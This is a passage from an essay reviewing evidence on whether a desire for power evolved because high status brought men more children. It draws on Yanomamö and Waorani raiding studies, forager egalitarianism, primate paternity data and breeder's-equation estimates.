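|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 1.0 | 78 | 0.2 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.6 | 58 | 0.9 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 2.8 | 61 | 2.0 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 7.0 | 46 | 4.2 |
| All | 137 | 4.9 | 243 | 1.6 |

Overall, killers had about three times as many children as other men, and accounts of the study often repeat that ratio. Much of the difference came from age, because more than half the killers were over 40 and more than half the other men were 30 or younger. If the other men had had the same mix of the four age groups as the killers, they would have averaged 3.0 children instead of 1.6, and the killers would have had about 60 per cent more children than them. The remaining difference came mainly from marriage, as killers over 40 had 2.1 wives on average, compared with 1.2 for other men of that age.

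The anthropologist Douglas Fry argued that Chagnon's age groups were too broad, since the oldest covers some 33 years and killers within it may have been older than the rest. Natural Born Nonkillers' *The discussion* (2011) reproduces an online exchange in which Fry calculated that a fuller correction for age alone removes 56 per cent of the killers' original advantage. A further correction for headmen, who usually had several wives, could remove all of it. Chagnon answered that large age differences within his groups were unlikely. But he had estimated everyone's age by eye, because the Yanomamö do not count years, so neither man could settle the point from the published table. In *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami* (2015), Ferguson goes further than Fry and denies that the data show any advantage for killers.

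Whether to correct for headmen depends on how men became headmen. Every headman in Chagnon's villages had killed. If a man's killings helped make him headman, leaving headmen out hides part of what he gained by killing. If he became headman because he had many relatives, and leadership then brought him wives, his killings may have had nothing to do with how many children he had. Chagnon wrote that the leader of a village's largest descent group always became its headman, which favours the second account. But he also found that killers did not come disproportionately from large descent groups.

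Chagnon's table leaves out dead men and their children. He considered the possibility that killers often died young, which would make the survivors look more successful than killers in general. He thought it unlikely, because many recent victims of violence were too young to have killed anyone. But the risks of raiding also include dying on a first raid, and men who died that way would not appear in the table as killers. The label "killer" was also broad, because everyone who shot an arrow into a victim had to perform the ritual, and one victim had been shot by 15 men.

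Chagnon was more careful about causation than many who cite him. He described killing as one of several things ambitious men did, and thought such men also worked harder and cared more about their relatives. Women's families may have preferred them for any of these reasons.

Critics also dispute how typical the fighting was. Ferguson describes how centuries of slave raids and epidemics, followed by a rubber boom, had reshaped Yanomamö life before Chagnon arrived. He thinks villages fought mainly over access to scarce steel tools. If he is right, the benefits of violence in the 1960s and 1970s may reflect unusual conditions rather than those in which most human ancestors lived.

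### Raiding among the Waorani and the Nyangatom

The Waorani of Ecuador were even more violent than the Yanomamö, but their fiercest men had less reproductive success. *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (2009), by Stephen Beckerman and his colleagues, uses interviews with 121 elders and the complete raiding histories of 95 warriors. According to *Warriors do not always get the girl* (2009), a press release from Beckerman's university, men who had gone on more raids had no more wives or children than milder men, and fewer of their children reached reproductive age. The study included dead men and accounted for age, which avoided two of the main objections to Chagnon's analysis.

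Beckerman's team also made a slightly different comparison from Chagnon's. They compared warriors who had raided more with those who had raided less, while Chagnon compared men who had killed with men who had not. Both results could be right if a few raids increase the number of children a man has but many raids reduce it. Beckerman's team favoured another explanation. Yanomamö wars had peaceful intervals in which a successful warrior could marry and raise children. The Waorani allowed no such intervals, tried to wipe out their enemies, and sometimes attacked over events in their grandparents' time. When peaceful contact began in 1958, only about 500 Waorani were left.

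Raiding could still help a Waorani man indirectly. According to a University of Utah article on later research, men formed alliances through raids, and allies from outside a man's close family widened his choice of marriage partners. Such an alliance could have helped timid members of a raiding party as much as its leader.

Glowacki and Wrangham, in *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population* (2014), studied the Nyangatom, cattle herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan. A husband's family pays more than 30 cattle for a bride, and sometimes as many as 100, so stealing livestock is an obvious way to pay for a marriage. Among 91 younger men, those who raided most had no more wives or children than others of similar age. Among 29 elders, the 11 whom other elders remembered as prolific raiders had more wives and children than the rest. Glowacki and Wrangham attribute the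 delay to the custom that a young raider must give most captured cattle to his father's older relatives, which earns him a claim on their herds that he can use years later.

Other explanations also fit the elders' results. Elders may remember a man as a great raider partly because he is now rich and has many wives. Raiders who died young are missing from the sample. Among younger raiders, those whose fathers had more wives raided more often, so family wealth may have both encouraged sons to raid and paid for their marriages.

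Glowacki and Wrangham also mention the Ache of Paraguay, where the children of men who had killed were more likely to survive. Together, these studies don't support a general rule that violent men leave more children. Violence seems to have helped some men where they could keep what they won and live long enough to use it.

### Income and children in industrial societies

In rich countries, the link between status and number of children long seemed to have disappeared or even reversed. In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. He reviewed evidence that wealthier and more successful people generally had fewer children, except in generations who had their families between about 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining's evidence contradicted Irons's prediction that culturally successful people would have the most children,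 and it came from some of the best-documented societies.

Daniel Pérusse offered a defence in 1993. He also found no relationship between status and the actual number of children in a sample of men from Quebec, but he then estimated how many conceptions each man would have caused without contraception, based on how often he had sex and with how many women. The number of women matters because a pregnant woman cannot conceive again. If each act has a 3 per cent chance of causing a conception, a man who has sex sixty times with one woman has an 84 per cent chance of making her pregnant. If he divides the sixty acts equally among three women, he will cause about 1.4 pregnancies on average.

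Status accounted for as much as 62 per cent of the variation in this estimate. Pérusse concluded that high-status men still behaved in ways that would once have given them more children, but that contraception and monogamy had ended the link between status and number of children. However, his figures relied on men's own accounts of their sex lives, and confident, successful men may exaggerate more than others.

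Later research found that status was still linked to number of children among men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies in which wealthier men in industrial societies had modestly more children, largely because poorer men were more often childless. One of these, by Barthold, Myrskylä and Jones (2012), concluded that childlessness explained why income and number of children were related differently for men and women in modern Europe. For example, if 10 per cent of rich men and 30 per cent of poor men never have children, and rich fathers average 2.2 children and poor fathers 2.3, then rich men overall average 2.0 children and poor men 1.6. A study that included only fathers would wrongly suggest that poor men have more children.

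Newer Swedish data are more complete because they come from population registers. Martin Kolk (2022) added up the incomes, from age 20 to 60, of people born from 1940 to 1970. Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every generation. Women with higher lifetime incomes had fewer children in the older generations but more in the younger ones. That change fits poorly with the idea that income matters only because men use it to compete for women. In a country with generous parental leave and childcare, a secure income may make it easier for anyone to have a family.

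Cause is hard to establish here as well. Fathers may work longer hours to support their children, and poor health can reduce both a man's income and his chance of finding a partner. Income is also an imprecise measure of power, since a dentist may earn more than a mayor but has authority over far fewer people.

A weak link between status and number of children today is little evidence of whether power once helped men reproduce, because an inherited taste for status, like the taste for sugar, could survive long after contraception had removed its effect on births. A positive link in modern Sweden is also poor evidence that status helped men reproduce in the distant past, since it may depend on wages, welfare and family planning that did not exist then. Pérusse's defence could make the theory impossible to test in modern countries, because no result would count against it if a positive correlation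 supported it and contraception explained away a missing one.

Records from before modern contraception provide a fairer test, but the results are mixed. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite a nineteenth-century Swedish parish where landowning men had more surviving children. In rural Finland in the same century, where families were more equal in wealth, being richer made little difference.

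## Hunter-gatherers, other primates and the age of the payoff to dominance

The timing objection to the idea that harems explain the desire for power is that kings with large harems are a recent development. Chiefdoms with hereditary leaders became common only about 5,000 years (some 200 generations) ago. Until less than 12,000 years ago, nearly everyone lived by hunting, gathering or fishing, and many recent peoples who live this way refuse to take orders. If most human ancestors did the same, a man who tried to rule his neighbours had little chance of gaining extra wives that way, and his neighbours might have killed him.

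At the rate in the earlier illustration, steady selection could change people's appetite for power a great deal in 200 generations. The main problem is that selection under kings could act only on people who had kings, and large parts of the world had none until the last few centuries. A taste for power that evolved in early states should therefore be weak or missing among peoples whose ancestors never lived in one. If such peoples also have men who try to dominate others, the taste is older than the harems, or it has some other origin.

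### How foragers control would-be bosses

The American anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied both tribal peoples and wild chimpanzees. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he took up a puzzle from the anthropologist Bruce Knauft. The other African apes have strong hierarchies, nomadic foragers have hardly any, and kingdoms have extreme ones, so a graph of hierarchy in human evolution would look like a U. Knauft asked how people could lose a tendency towards hierarchy for so long and then regain it so quickly.

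Boehm argued that hunter-gatherers never lost the drive to dominate. In a nomadic band, the people who would otherwise be subordinates unite against anyone who tries to dominate them. He describes this as an upside-down hierarchy, in which the weak together dominate the strong. Maintaining it takes constant effort because somebody is usually willing to test the limits.

The !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, as the anthropologist Richard Lee described them, check a successful hunter's pride before he has misbehaved. A man who has killed a large animal sits quietly until someone asks about his day, then says that he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, or maybe just a tiny animal. The men who come to carry the meat home complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everyone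 else as his servants, so they call his meat worthless to "cool his heart". A rule about arrows has a similar effect. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal shares out the meat, and because men often trade arrows, he may not have been on the hunt.

If ridicule fails, a band may ignore a leader's orders, stop speaking to him or choose another leader. The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. The Netsilik, an Inuit people of northern Canada, once executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them. Weapons make such killings easier, and chimpanzees have no comparable weapons to use against a strong male. Summers describes Paul Bingham's theory that spears and other projectiles allowed many people to attack one man at once from a distance, at little risk to each attacker.

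Boehm's evidence shows that these practices are widespread, but not how often they work. There were too few good descriptions for a representative sample of societies, so he searched for any source with useful information, including evidence of domination. He cites the Netsilik execution as an example of how little detail most reports contain. An anthropologist who stays for a year or two may also never see a band deal with a serious bully.

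The same evidence partly answers the timing objection. People would not need to ridicule good hunters and depose leaders if nobody tried to rise above the rest, so even foragers without any tradition of kingship evidently expect some men to try. Political equality also did not end competition over women. Boehm reports that many killings among foragers result from men fighting over women.

### Were earlier foragers like recent ones?

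Boehm assumed that recent nomadic foragers lived much as people did before farming. Singh and Glowacki (2022) dispute this in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, arguing that by the time anthropologists arrived, farmers and industrial states had taken many of the best places to live, such as the Nile valley and the coast of South Africa. They add that foragers had traded with stronger neighbours, and sometimes served them, for centuries.

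The !Kung are an awkward case for Boehm in this respect. In the 1920s Tswana headmen took control of their territory, and many families became dependants of herders. A report from 1928 says that a !Kung leader had considerable influence, though he was not a despot. That report and a later account both describe leadership as hereditary and open only to men. Lee did his fieldwork in the 1960s, so some of the equality he saw may have been a result of outsiders taking over the leaders' work.

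Other foragers were unequal. In the 1500s the Calusa of Florida lived mainly on fish and shellfish, but a hereditary ruler collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages and supported full-time soldiers. On the Pacific coast of North America, peoples such as the Tlingit and Haida had inherited ranks, some kept slaves, and chiefs could have several wives. In much of Australia, older men together held authority over younger ones. Among the Tiwi, off the north coast, some old men had ten or more wives while many younger men had none.

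Singh and Glowacki list unequal or settled foragers in 34 regions. These foragers usually lived where food was abundant, reliable and concentrated, such as along a salmon river. One explanation, based on the skew models described earlier, is that people who depend on such a place have nowhere better to go, so whoever controls it can demand more of them.

Despite these examples, polygyny is not common among foragers. Ross and colleagues cite figures in which, on average, 14 per cent of married forager men had more than one wife and 21 per cent of married women shared a husband. Of the 25 foraging populations in their own data, only two practised polygyny widely.

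Inequality among foragers in the distant past is harder to show. In Europe, archaeologists have found children buried with ivory objects and other goods that took great skill and time to make. The children can't have earned these goods, so the graves suggest inherited rank. But nearly all the clear evidence comes from Europe and the Mediterranean in the last 35,000 years, and graves don't show how many wives a man had.

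For Africa, where most earlier human evolution took place, Singh and Glowacki list 27 sites from roughly 130,000 to 40,000 years ago at which people used rich, reliable foods, mostly from the sea, lakes or rivers. Four have large shell heaps. The sites show that people had the kind of food supply that supports chiefs elsewhere, but not that they had chiefs. Better evidence may lie under water, because the sea is now about 120 metres higher than at the coldest point of the last ice age.

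Even if unequal societies were rare, they could have contained many people. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 areas of equal size, 499 of which have between 10 and 16 people per 100 square kilometres, like the !Kung. The last has 2,500, the highest density known among New Guinean foragers, and so contains between 24 and 33 per cent of the total population. This share depends heavily on the density assumed for the last area. With 250 people per 100 square kilometres instead, it falls to between 3 and 5 per cent.

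Wengrow and Graeber (2015), in *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, suggest that many Ice Age people deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. Recent foragers did change in this way. Some Arctic peoples spent the summer in small mobile camps and the winter in large villages. On the North American plains, military societies enforced order during buffalo hunts and large gatherings, when people needed to coordinate.

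Singh and Glowacki argue that their more varied picture of the past explains why people seek dominance even in egalitarian societies. If some ancestors lived in societies where dominance increased reproductive success, selection could have preserved the desire for it. Boehm explains the same behaviour as something people inherited from apes and never lost. Both accounts are therefore consistent with ambitious foragers, whose behaviour can't be used to decide between them.

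### Reproductive inequality in humans and 49 other mammals

If power had usually brought men many more children, men's reproduction should be very unequal, as it is among males in many other mammals. To test this, Ross and colleagues collected records of 80,223 men and women in 90 present-day and historical societies, along with comparable data for 49 species of wild mammal, 12 of them primates. They excluded animal studies that had counted only matings.

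They measured inequality with an index called M, which separates real differences in reproduction from the effects of luck and age. M is zero if reproduction is as unequal as chance alone would make it, positive if it is more unequal, and negative if it is more equal. For a large group in which everyone has had the same time to reproduce, M is roughly the variance in number of offspring divided by the square of the mean, minus one divided by the mean. If men average five children with a variance of 5, as they would by luck alone, M is 5/25 − 1/5, or zero. If the variance is 15, M is 0.4. M also adjusts for age, because a man of 25 with one child may be reproducing as fast as a man of 50 with five.

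Human males had less reproductive skew than males of other mammals on average, and less than other male primates. The difference in skew between the sexes was also smaller in humans. Human females were near the mammalian average. All the human societies fell within a rather small part of the range of other mammals.

The prevalence of monogamy explains only part of this. The table compares 14 human societies where polygyny is common with 41 polygynous mammal species. It uses the square root of M because some species have extremely high values. The model gives an 89 per cent probability that each true difference lies in the range shown.

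| Measure | Humans minus other mammals | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Skew among males | −0.59 | −0.87 to −0.32 |
| Skew among females | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.43 |
| Male skew minus female skew | −0.80 | −1.03 to −0.53 |

One likely reason is that human children need a great deal from both parents. A male elephant seal gives his young almost nothing but his genes, so ten mates can bring him ten times as many pups. A man who feeds his children gains much less from each extra wife, because his wives have to share what he has.

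Shared care can't explain the human pattern by itself, because reproduction turned out to be very unequal in monogamous mammals. In a pack of African wild dogs, for example, usually only one pair breeds and the others help raise the pups. Skew is therefore high in both sexes, with a few males and a few females having most of the young. Humans have neither this kind of monopoly nor the intense polygyny of elephant seals.

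Ross and colleagues also expected male skew to be lower in societies whose laws or customs impose monogamy, but they found no reliable difference. In the 19 societies with more precise data on marriage, however, male skew rose with the share of women in polygynous marriages. They think customs restrain polygyny even where the law permits it, because male skew is about the same among farmers as among foragers, even though wealth is far more unequal among farmers.

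These results limit how strongly selection could have favored men with power. If men differ only moderately in how many children they have, no male trait can have made an enormous difference to the average man's reproduction. But the data do not include status, and the same skew could arise whether the men with the most children were leaders or healthy men with no authority. The records also describe people of recent centuries. Older evidence is indirect, such as the difference in body size between men and women, which fits a history of mild to moderate polygyny.

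### Rank and fatherhood in chimpanzees and bonobos

Humans' closest living relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, can help show how old the payoff to dominance is. The two species are equally closely related to humans. Females of both mate with several males, so researchers use DNA to identify fathers. According to McCarthy (2020), male chimpanzees form a linear hierarchy, and the top male typically fathers more than his share of the young. In one small community in Uganda, the top male fathered seven of the eight infants born over five years.

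At Gombe in Tanzania, low-ranking male chimpanzees had more offspring than they would if males simply queued for fertile females by rank. Some led a female away from the group. Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues (2021) found in *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* that subordinate males at Gombe with strong bonds to the top male fathered more young, as did males with many strong bonds in general. Selection on male chimpanzees can therefore favour skill at making allies as well as at winning fights.

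*Reproductive inequality among males in the genus Pan* (Mouginot, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most successful male in a bonobo group fathers 69 per cent of the young on average, compared with 44 per cent in chimpanzees. The paper notes that people often portray bonobos as the more egalitarian species. Female bonobos form alliances against males, and most males can't force them to mate. At Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, top-ranking males fathered nine of 11 offspring in two groups, according to *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba*.

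Toda and Furuichi (2026), in *Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank‐Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females*, investigated how this happens. They and their assistants followed individual bonobos at Wamba for more than 1,000 hours and estimated when each female was fertile. Males of all ranks mated about equally often, but high-ranking males had a disproportionate share of matings with females who were likely to conceive. Low-ranking males turned to other females when fertile ones were present.

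A male bonobo's rank also depends partly on his mother, who may support him in fights and help him reach fertile females. At Wamba, the top-ranking female was the mother of the males ranked first, second and fourth. A researcher quoted in a press release about an earlier study (Caputo 2017) suggests that females may also choose high-ranking males. A male can therefore father most of a group's young without being able to dominate its females. High reproductive skew in bonobos is evidence that high rank helps males reproduce, but not that tyranny over the whole group does.

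The average shares of 69 and 44 per cent probably overstate inequality over a lifetime, because a male may hold the top rank for only a few years before another replaces him. The top male at Wamba was 19 years old, while the fifth-ranked was about 48 and may have had more success when younger. The groups are also small, so a few births can change the figures considerably.

Since high-ranking males benefit in both chimpanzees and bonobos, they probably also benefited in the ancestor these species shared with humans, which Boehm places 5 to 7 million years ago. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because chimpanzees and bonobos separated from each other after their common line had split from the human one, so they are closer to one case than two. The payoff also seems to have shrunk a great deal later in the human line. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found a much weaker correlation between status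 and reproduction in men than in other male primates, though it was still positive among foragers.

### High-ranking females in 86 species

Power can help males reproduce by giving them extra mates, as in harems. Among mammals in general, high-ranking females also have more surviving young, which requires a different explanation. Shivani, Huchard and Lukas (2021), in *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals*, combined 444 results from 187 studies of 86 non-human species. Reviewers approved their predictions and methods before the analysis, which reduced the temptation to adjust the predictions to fit the results.

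Higher-ranking females generally had greater reproductive success. Rank made more difference to how many young they produced than to their own survival or that of their young. The benefit was largest in species where one dominant female breeds and the others help her, such as wolves and meerkats. It was also larger than usual where unrelated females live together and have distinct relationships with one another. Rank did not matter more where food was scarce, although Shivani and colleagues had expected it to.

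The average may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a clear advantage for dominant females than a finding of no advantage. Good health may also help a female both win fights and have more young. In some species the daughters of high-ranking mothers inherit their rank, so a female can benefit from high rank without having competed hard for it.

These results suggest that an evolved interest in rank could serve purposes other than gaining mates. A dominant female can gain food and safety, or prevent other females from breeding. Women's ambition therefore need not be a side effect of selection on men. The benefits of rank in so many species also suggest that the dispositions to seek it could be much older than humans. But a female hyena that drives another from a carcass does not govern her, so this evidence is less informative about the desire to command other people.

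Shivani and colleagues also describe the possibility that selection favours females who find the position that best suits their strength and opportunities, rather than making every female compete for the top position. A weak female who constantly challenged stronger ones could have fewer young than one who accepted a low rank.

### When trying to dominate pays

The same reasoning applies to men in a forager band. Suppose a man who never tries to dominate others has four surviving children. One who tries and succeeds has eight, and one who tries and fails has two, because his neighbours exile or kill him. Men who try then have more surviving children on average only if they succeed more than a third of the time. Suppose they succeed one time in ten in most bands, where others unite against them, but six times in ten in a few villages with rich fisheries.

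| Disposition | Children in an egalitarian band | Children in a rich village | Average if 90 per cent live in bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try to dominate | 2.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Never try | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Try only in rich villages | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

A man who always tries to dominate does worst. He would do better than a man who never tries only if nearly half the population lived in rich villages. A man who decides according to his situation does best even though good opportunities are rare, but his advantage is small and depends on judging them correctly. If he wrongly tries to dominate in more than about one egalitarian band in eight, he does worse than a man who never tries. Selection should therefore favour watching for opportunities and being cautious about taking them.

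The numbers are invented, but they show how selection could preserve an interest in dominance through a long period in which most attempts failed. This explanation fits the observations better than a fixed drive to dominate or a fixed preference for equality. !Kung hunters deny their success because they know how others will react. People on the North American plains accepted policing during a buffalo hunt and did without it the rest of the year. Such changes happen within months, so they can't be due to genetic differences between people who accept authority and people who don't.

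Ancestral life probably favoured resistance to domination as well. A man who let another take his wife or food would have had fewer surviving children, and joining with others to stop a bully often carried little risk once many people were armed. Boehm therefore thinks that people inherited contradictory tendencies to dominate, to submit and to resent being dominated. A man with all three could help depose a leader and later try to take his place.

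## Whether a reproductive payoff shows that the desire for power is an adaptation

Researchers who accept that high status often brought men more children still disagree about whether this shows anything about what people evolved to want. The argument became heated in the late 1980s. Betzig and her colleague Paul Turke, with support from Alexander, studied adaptive behaviour by testing whether what people did raised their reproductive success. Donald Symons, an anthropologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, objected that such tests cannot show what selection designed the mind to do. Tooby and Cosmides agreed with him, and all three wanted evidence of adaptations.

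### The case against counting children

Symons (1990) argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation means claiming that, in the past, ancestors with genes for the trait had more children than ancestors without them, because of the trait. His example was the lens of the eye, whose structure makes it obvious that it focuses light on the retina. Nobody would learn more about its purpose by counting the children of people with good and bad eyesight.

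Counting children can also mislead. Fever may help the body fight infection, yet people with high fevers may have fewer children than people without fever because they are ill. A desire for power would likewise look harmful if men mostly felt it when rivals threatened them. A useless trait can look beneficial if good health produces both the trait and large families. A benefit too small to detect in a village of fifty men could still matter a great deal over thousands of generations.

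Even a strong, genuine correlation between power and reproductive success may reveal little about the mind. People who get out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who don't. A researcher who proved this would learn nothing new about how the eyes and brain detect moving objects, and would be wrong to conclude that people have a mechanism specialized for detecting trucks.

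Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that because people receive their genes at conception, the number of children they go on to have can't explain why they have those genes. If their behaviour suits present conditions, that is because present conditions happen to resemble past ones. A match between behaviour and reproductive success therefore needs an explanation. They compared it to the discovery that the coastlines on either side of the Atlantic match, which made sense only once geologists understood how continents move.

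They added that comparisons between individuals miss traits that everyone shares. If selection gave all humans the same desire for power long ago, no differences in that desire remain to compare with differences in family size. A study could then find no correlation even though the desire was an adaptation.

The biologist Austin Hughes had taken the opposite view in 1987, calling it very weak to explain present behaviour by its past advantages. People's taste for sugar makes sense only in light of the past, so he was wrong in principle. But his objection has some practical force, because explanations based on the distant past are much easier to invent than to check, and nobody can count the children of Ice Age leaders.

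### The case for starting with behaviour

*Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (Alexander, 1990) defends the research that Symons had attacked. Alexander argued that selection affects a psychological mechanism only through the behaviour it produces, and that the mechanism is usually hidden. Researchers can't work out how it operates without some idea of what it is for, so they have to begin with what people do and what results from it. He complained that Symons had demanded mechanisms without describing any. Darwin knew nothing about genes when he explained how sterile worker insects could evolve, and Alexander thought that dismissing anthropologists because their explanations were incomplete was as unfair as dismissing Darwin would have been.

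Alexander also answered the objection that many customs are too recent to have a genetic basis. Symons had criticised a study of Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman has several husbands, because its explanation relied on landlords, monasteries and taxes. He argued that selection had not had time to produce genes for polyandry in response to these. Alexander replied that the explanation did not require such genes. Selection could have favoured people who were good at judging which kind of marriage would benefit them reproductively, and such people would choose polyandry where it did.

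Alexander's father, a farmer, planted grass in drainage channels to stop erosion, which none of his neighbours had done. He got his ideas from magazines and university circulars, and chose those that seemed likely to work on his land. There are no genes for grassing a channel, but Alexander thought it reasonable to expect that, on average, such decisions helped people to reproduce, because selection had shaped the ability to make them.

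Betzig had already replied to the critics in a 1989 article, *Rethinking Human Ethology*. Alexander credits her, among others, with the argument that researchers can investigate design only while or after studying what the behaviour achieves, and he cites her in support of the view that the two kinds of research are compatible. According to Symons, she rightly criticised the British researcher Robin Dunbar for leaving the history out of natural history. So she did not deny that the past mattered, although Tooby and Cosmides listed her article among works that emphasise the present.

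Betzig later concluded that people often, but not always, respond adaptively to their environments, and that some puzzles remain. Symons thought such conclusions were not very informative. Something in people's brains must produce whatever adaptive behaviour they show, and counting their children does not identify it. He added that people in industrial societies deliberately have far fewer children than they know they could. If researchers treat adaptive behaviour as support for their theory and the rest as puzzles, the theory can hardly fail. This criticism is less fair to Betzig's work on despotism, because she had predicted in advance that rulers who could kill with impunity would have larger harems, and the data could have proved her wrong.

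The two sides also disagreed about Chagnon's study of Yanomamö killers. Turke argued that if fierce men have more children, this is evidence that men evolved to seek a reputation for fierceness where conditions favour it. Symons answered that Chagnon had counted the children of killers, not of men with fierce reputations, and that many different psychologies could produce the same result. Killers might have an appetite for violence, but they might equally be imitating successful men or pursuing whatever their culture admires. Symons did think the study was useful as a description of the conditions in which people may have evolved, because it suggested that violence between groups was normal and that violent men were not mainly misfits.

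Counts of children are good evidence that status increased men's reproductive success in particular societies, but Symons is right that they don't show what went on in the minds of high-status men.

The best defence of these studies also gives little support to Yudkowsky's theory. Alexander wrote that people pursuing wealth and rank imitate success and avoid copying failure, persistently enough to imply that the tendency evolved. But if people have a general tendency to copy the successful, they will seek power wherever powerful people visibly live well, even without a specific desire for power.

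### Four explanations of the same behaviour

This dispute never produced an agreed method. Brown and Richerson (2014), in *Applying evolutionary theory to human behaviour*, still describe evolutionary psychology, human behavioural ecology and the study of cultural evolution as separate fields. Researchers who study cultural evolution point out that people inherit customs and positions as well as genes. Betzig once suggested that culture was unimportant, but Irons, who helped to found Darwinian anthropology, calls this a "maverick" view.

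Each field tends to favour a different explanation of why powerful men had more children. Yudkowsky proposes that people have a specific drive for power and enjoy controlling others for its own sake. People may instead want status or sex, and seek power as one way to get them. When Symons listed the basic motives behind social life, he included status, self-esteem, sensual pleasure and the wish to hold on to sexual partners and other useful people, but not power. People may also learn from experience what power brings and plan accordingly, as Alexander's farmers did with new methods. Finally, a man may have power because his society's customs gave it to him, regardless of what he wanted.

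| Explanation | Women | Rulers who can't have children | Contraception | People who refuse power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific drive for power | Feel it too, perhaps less strongly than men | Enjoy ruling as much as others do | Leaves ambition unchanged | Have a weak drive, or expect to fail |
| General desire for status or sex | Seek power where it brings them respect or partners | Enjoy the respect, and sex if they are able | Leaves ambition unchanged | Can get respect or sex more easily elsewhere |
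| Learning and planning | Seek power where they see other women gain from it | Seek safety, wealth or some public goal | Matters only to people who want power in order to have children | Think the costs exceed the gains |
| Culturally inherited position | Rule where custom allows it | Rule because they were next in line | Makes no difference to who inherits | Are reluctant heirs, if custom lets them refuse |

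The use of contraception doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because none of them requires that people seek power with the aim of having children. The philosopher David Buller accused some evolutionary psychologists of treating the evolved function of a desire as if it were a hidden motive. In *Response to Buller*, Hagen agreed that this is a mistake but denied that it was common. For example, a woman may find handsome men more attractive around ovulation without intending to get good genes for her children.

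Childless rulers are slightly more informative, although some of them, like the eunuch Bagoas, may have wanted only safety or wealth. To detect a specific drive for power, we would need to know whether such people still sought command when they could keep their safety, wealth and reputation without it. The Roman emperor Diocletian came close to this situation when he retired to a palace in 305. According to an ancient account, when former colleagues asked him to return, he told them about the cabbages he had grown. His retirement counts against the idea that power is addictive, but he had ruled for twenty years and had been seriously ill, and most emperors never stepped down.

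Women's ambition is compatible with the hypothesis that the desire for power evolved because it brought men extra wives. Daughters inherit most of the same genes as sons, so they could inherit the desire even if it evolved through its benefits to men. Men have nipples for a similar reason, although only women's nipples feed babies. Wu Zetian, who took the throne of China for herself in 690, was already the mother of two emperors and had little to gain in descendants. She may have loved power, or she may have feared what her rivals would do if she lost it.

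Changes over time are a better test. Women's share of seats in the world's parliaments has more than doubled since the mid-1990s, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. If people learn what power can bring them, women's ambition should rise as more offices open to them. A drive that evolved mainly in men would leave a gap in ambition even where men and women had the same opportunities and rewards. But no country has fully achieved that equality, so a remaining gap could come from either an evolved difference or the remaining inequality.

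Inherited position explains the large families of many hereditary kings, even if they wanted nothing unusual. It explains usurpers and election candidates much less well, since they have to work to gain power. For them, a desire for status combined with the ability to plan accounts for nearly everything in the table. A specific drive for power would add to this explanation only if people still wanted control over others when it brought them no respect, comfort or safety. Such a drive could exist alongside the other causes, so evidence for one of them does not rule it out.

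### How much selection harems could cause

If a specific drive for power exists, emperors' harems probably contributed very little to its evolution. Suppose, for example, that one man in a million is a ruler, that his drive for power is 3 standard deviations above the average, and that he has 150 times as many children as the average man. If other men have five children each, the ruler has 750, which is fewer than the 888 that Guinness credited to Moulay Ismail but far more than Scheidel thought likely.

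The ruler's contribution to selection among men is the share of men who are rulers multiplied by his extra reproduction and his extra drive: 0.000001 × (150 − 1) × 3, or about 0.00045 standard deviations. He alone raises the average drive of fathers by that amount, counting each father once for every child. The effect is tiny because only 750 of the five million children born to all the men are his.

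Suppose the drive is correlated with reproductive success across all men at 0.19, the figure von Rueden and Jaeggi found for status. A man's relative fitness is his number of children divided by the average number. If men average five children with a standard deviation of three, the standard deviation of relative fitness is 0.6. The amount of selection among men is the correlation multiplied by this standard deviation, 0.19 × 0.6, or about 0.11 standard deviations. That is about 250 times as much as the ruler adds.

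The table uses the breeder's equation, R = h²S, to convert these figures into changes per generation. As in the earlier illustration, heritability is 0.3, and S is half the figure for fathers because mothers do not differ from other women. The rows describe alternative cases, so their effects should not be added.

| Invented case | Fathers' excess drive, in standard deviations | Change per generation | Change over 200 generations |
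|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler per million men, as above | 0.00045 | 0.00007 | 0.01 |
| One minor chief per hundred men, with 4 times the average number of children and a drive 1 standard deviation above average | 0.03 | 0.0045 | 0.9 |
| Correlation of 0.19 between drive and reproductive success across all men | 0.11 | 0.017 | 3.4 |
| The same, if drive matters only through status and is correlated with it at 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 1.0 |

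Small reproductive advantages shared by many men contribute far more to selection than enormous advantages for a few. Minor chiefs with a few wives each together cause much more selection than an emperor, because there are so many more of them. Anyone who wants to show that selection increased the desire for power would do better to study ordinary headmen and hunters than Genghis Khan.

However, the third row can't realistically describe the last 5,000 years. If the average had risen by 3.4 standard deviations, only about one man in 3,000 at the start would have wanted power as much as the average man does now. Breeders do achieve changes of that size in crops and livestock, but they choose the parents in every generation and protect them from harmful side effects. There is also no good reason to stop at 200 generations, because status is linked to reproduction among foragers too. Over 2,000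 generations, or about 50,000 years, the same calculation gives an absurd change of 34 standard deviations.

Something in the calculation must be wrong, for which there are several likely reasons. The correlation of 0.19 is for status, which includes wealth, strength and hunting skill, and many men gain these without a special desire to control others. The last row of the table shows how quickly the effect shrinks when the link between drive and status is weak. Good health or a rich father may also bring a man both status and children regardless of his genes for ambition. In that case, the breeder's equation would predict a change that never happens.

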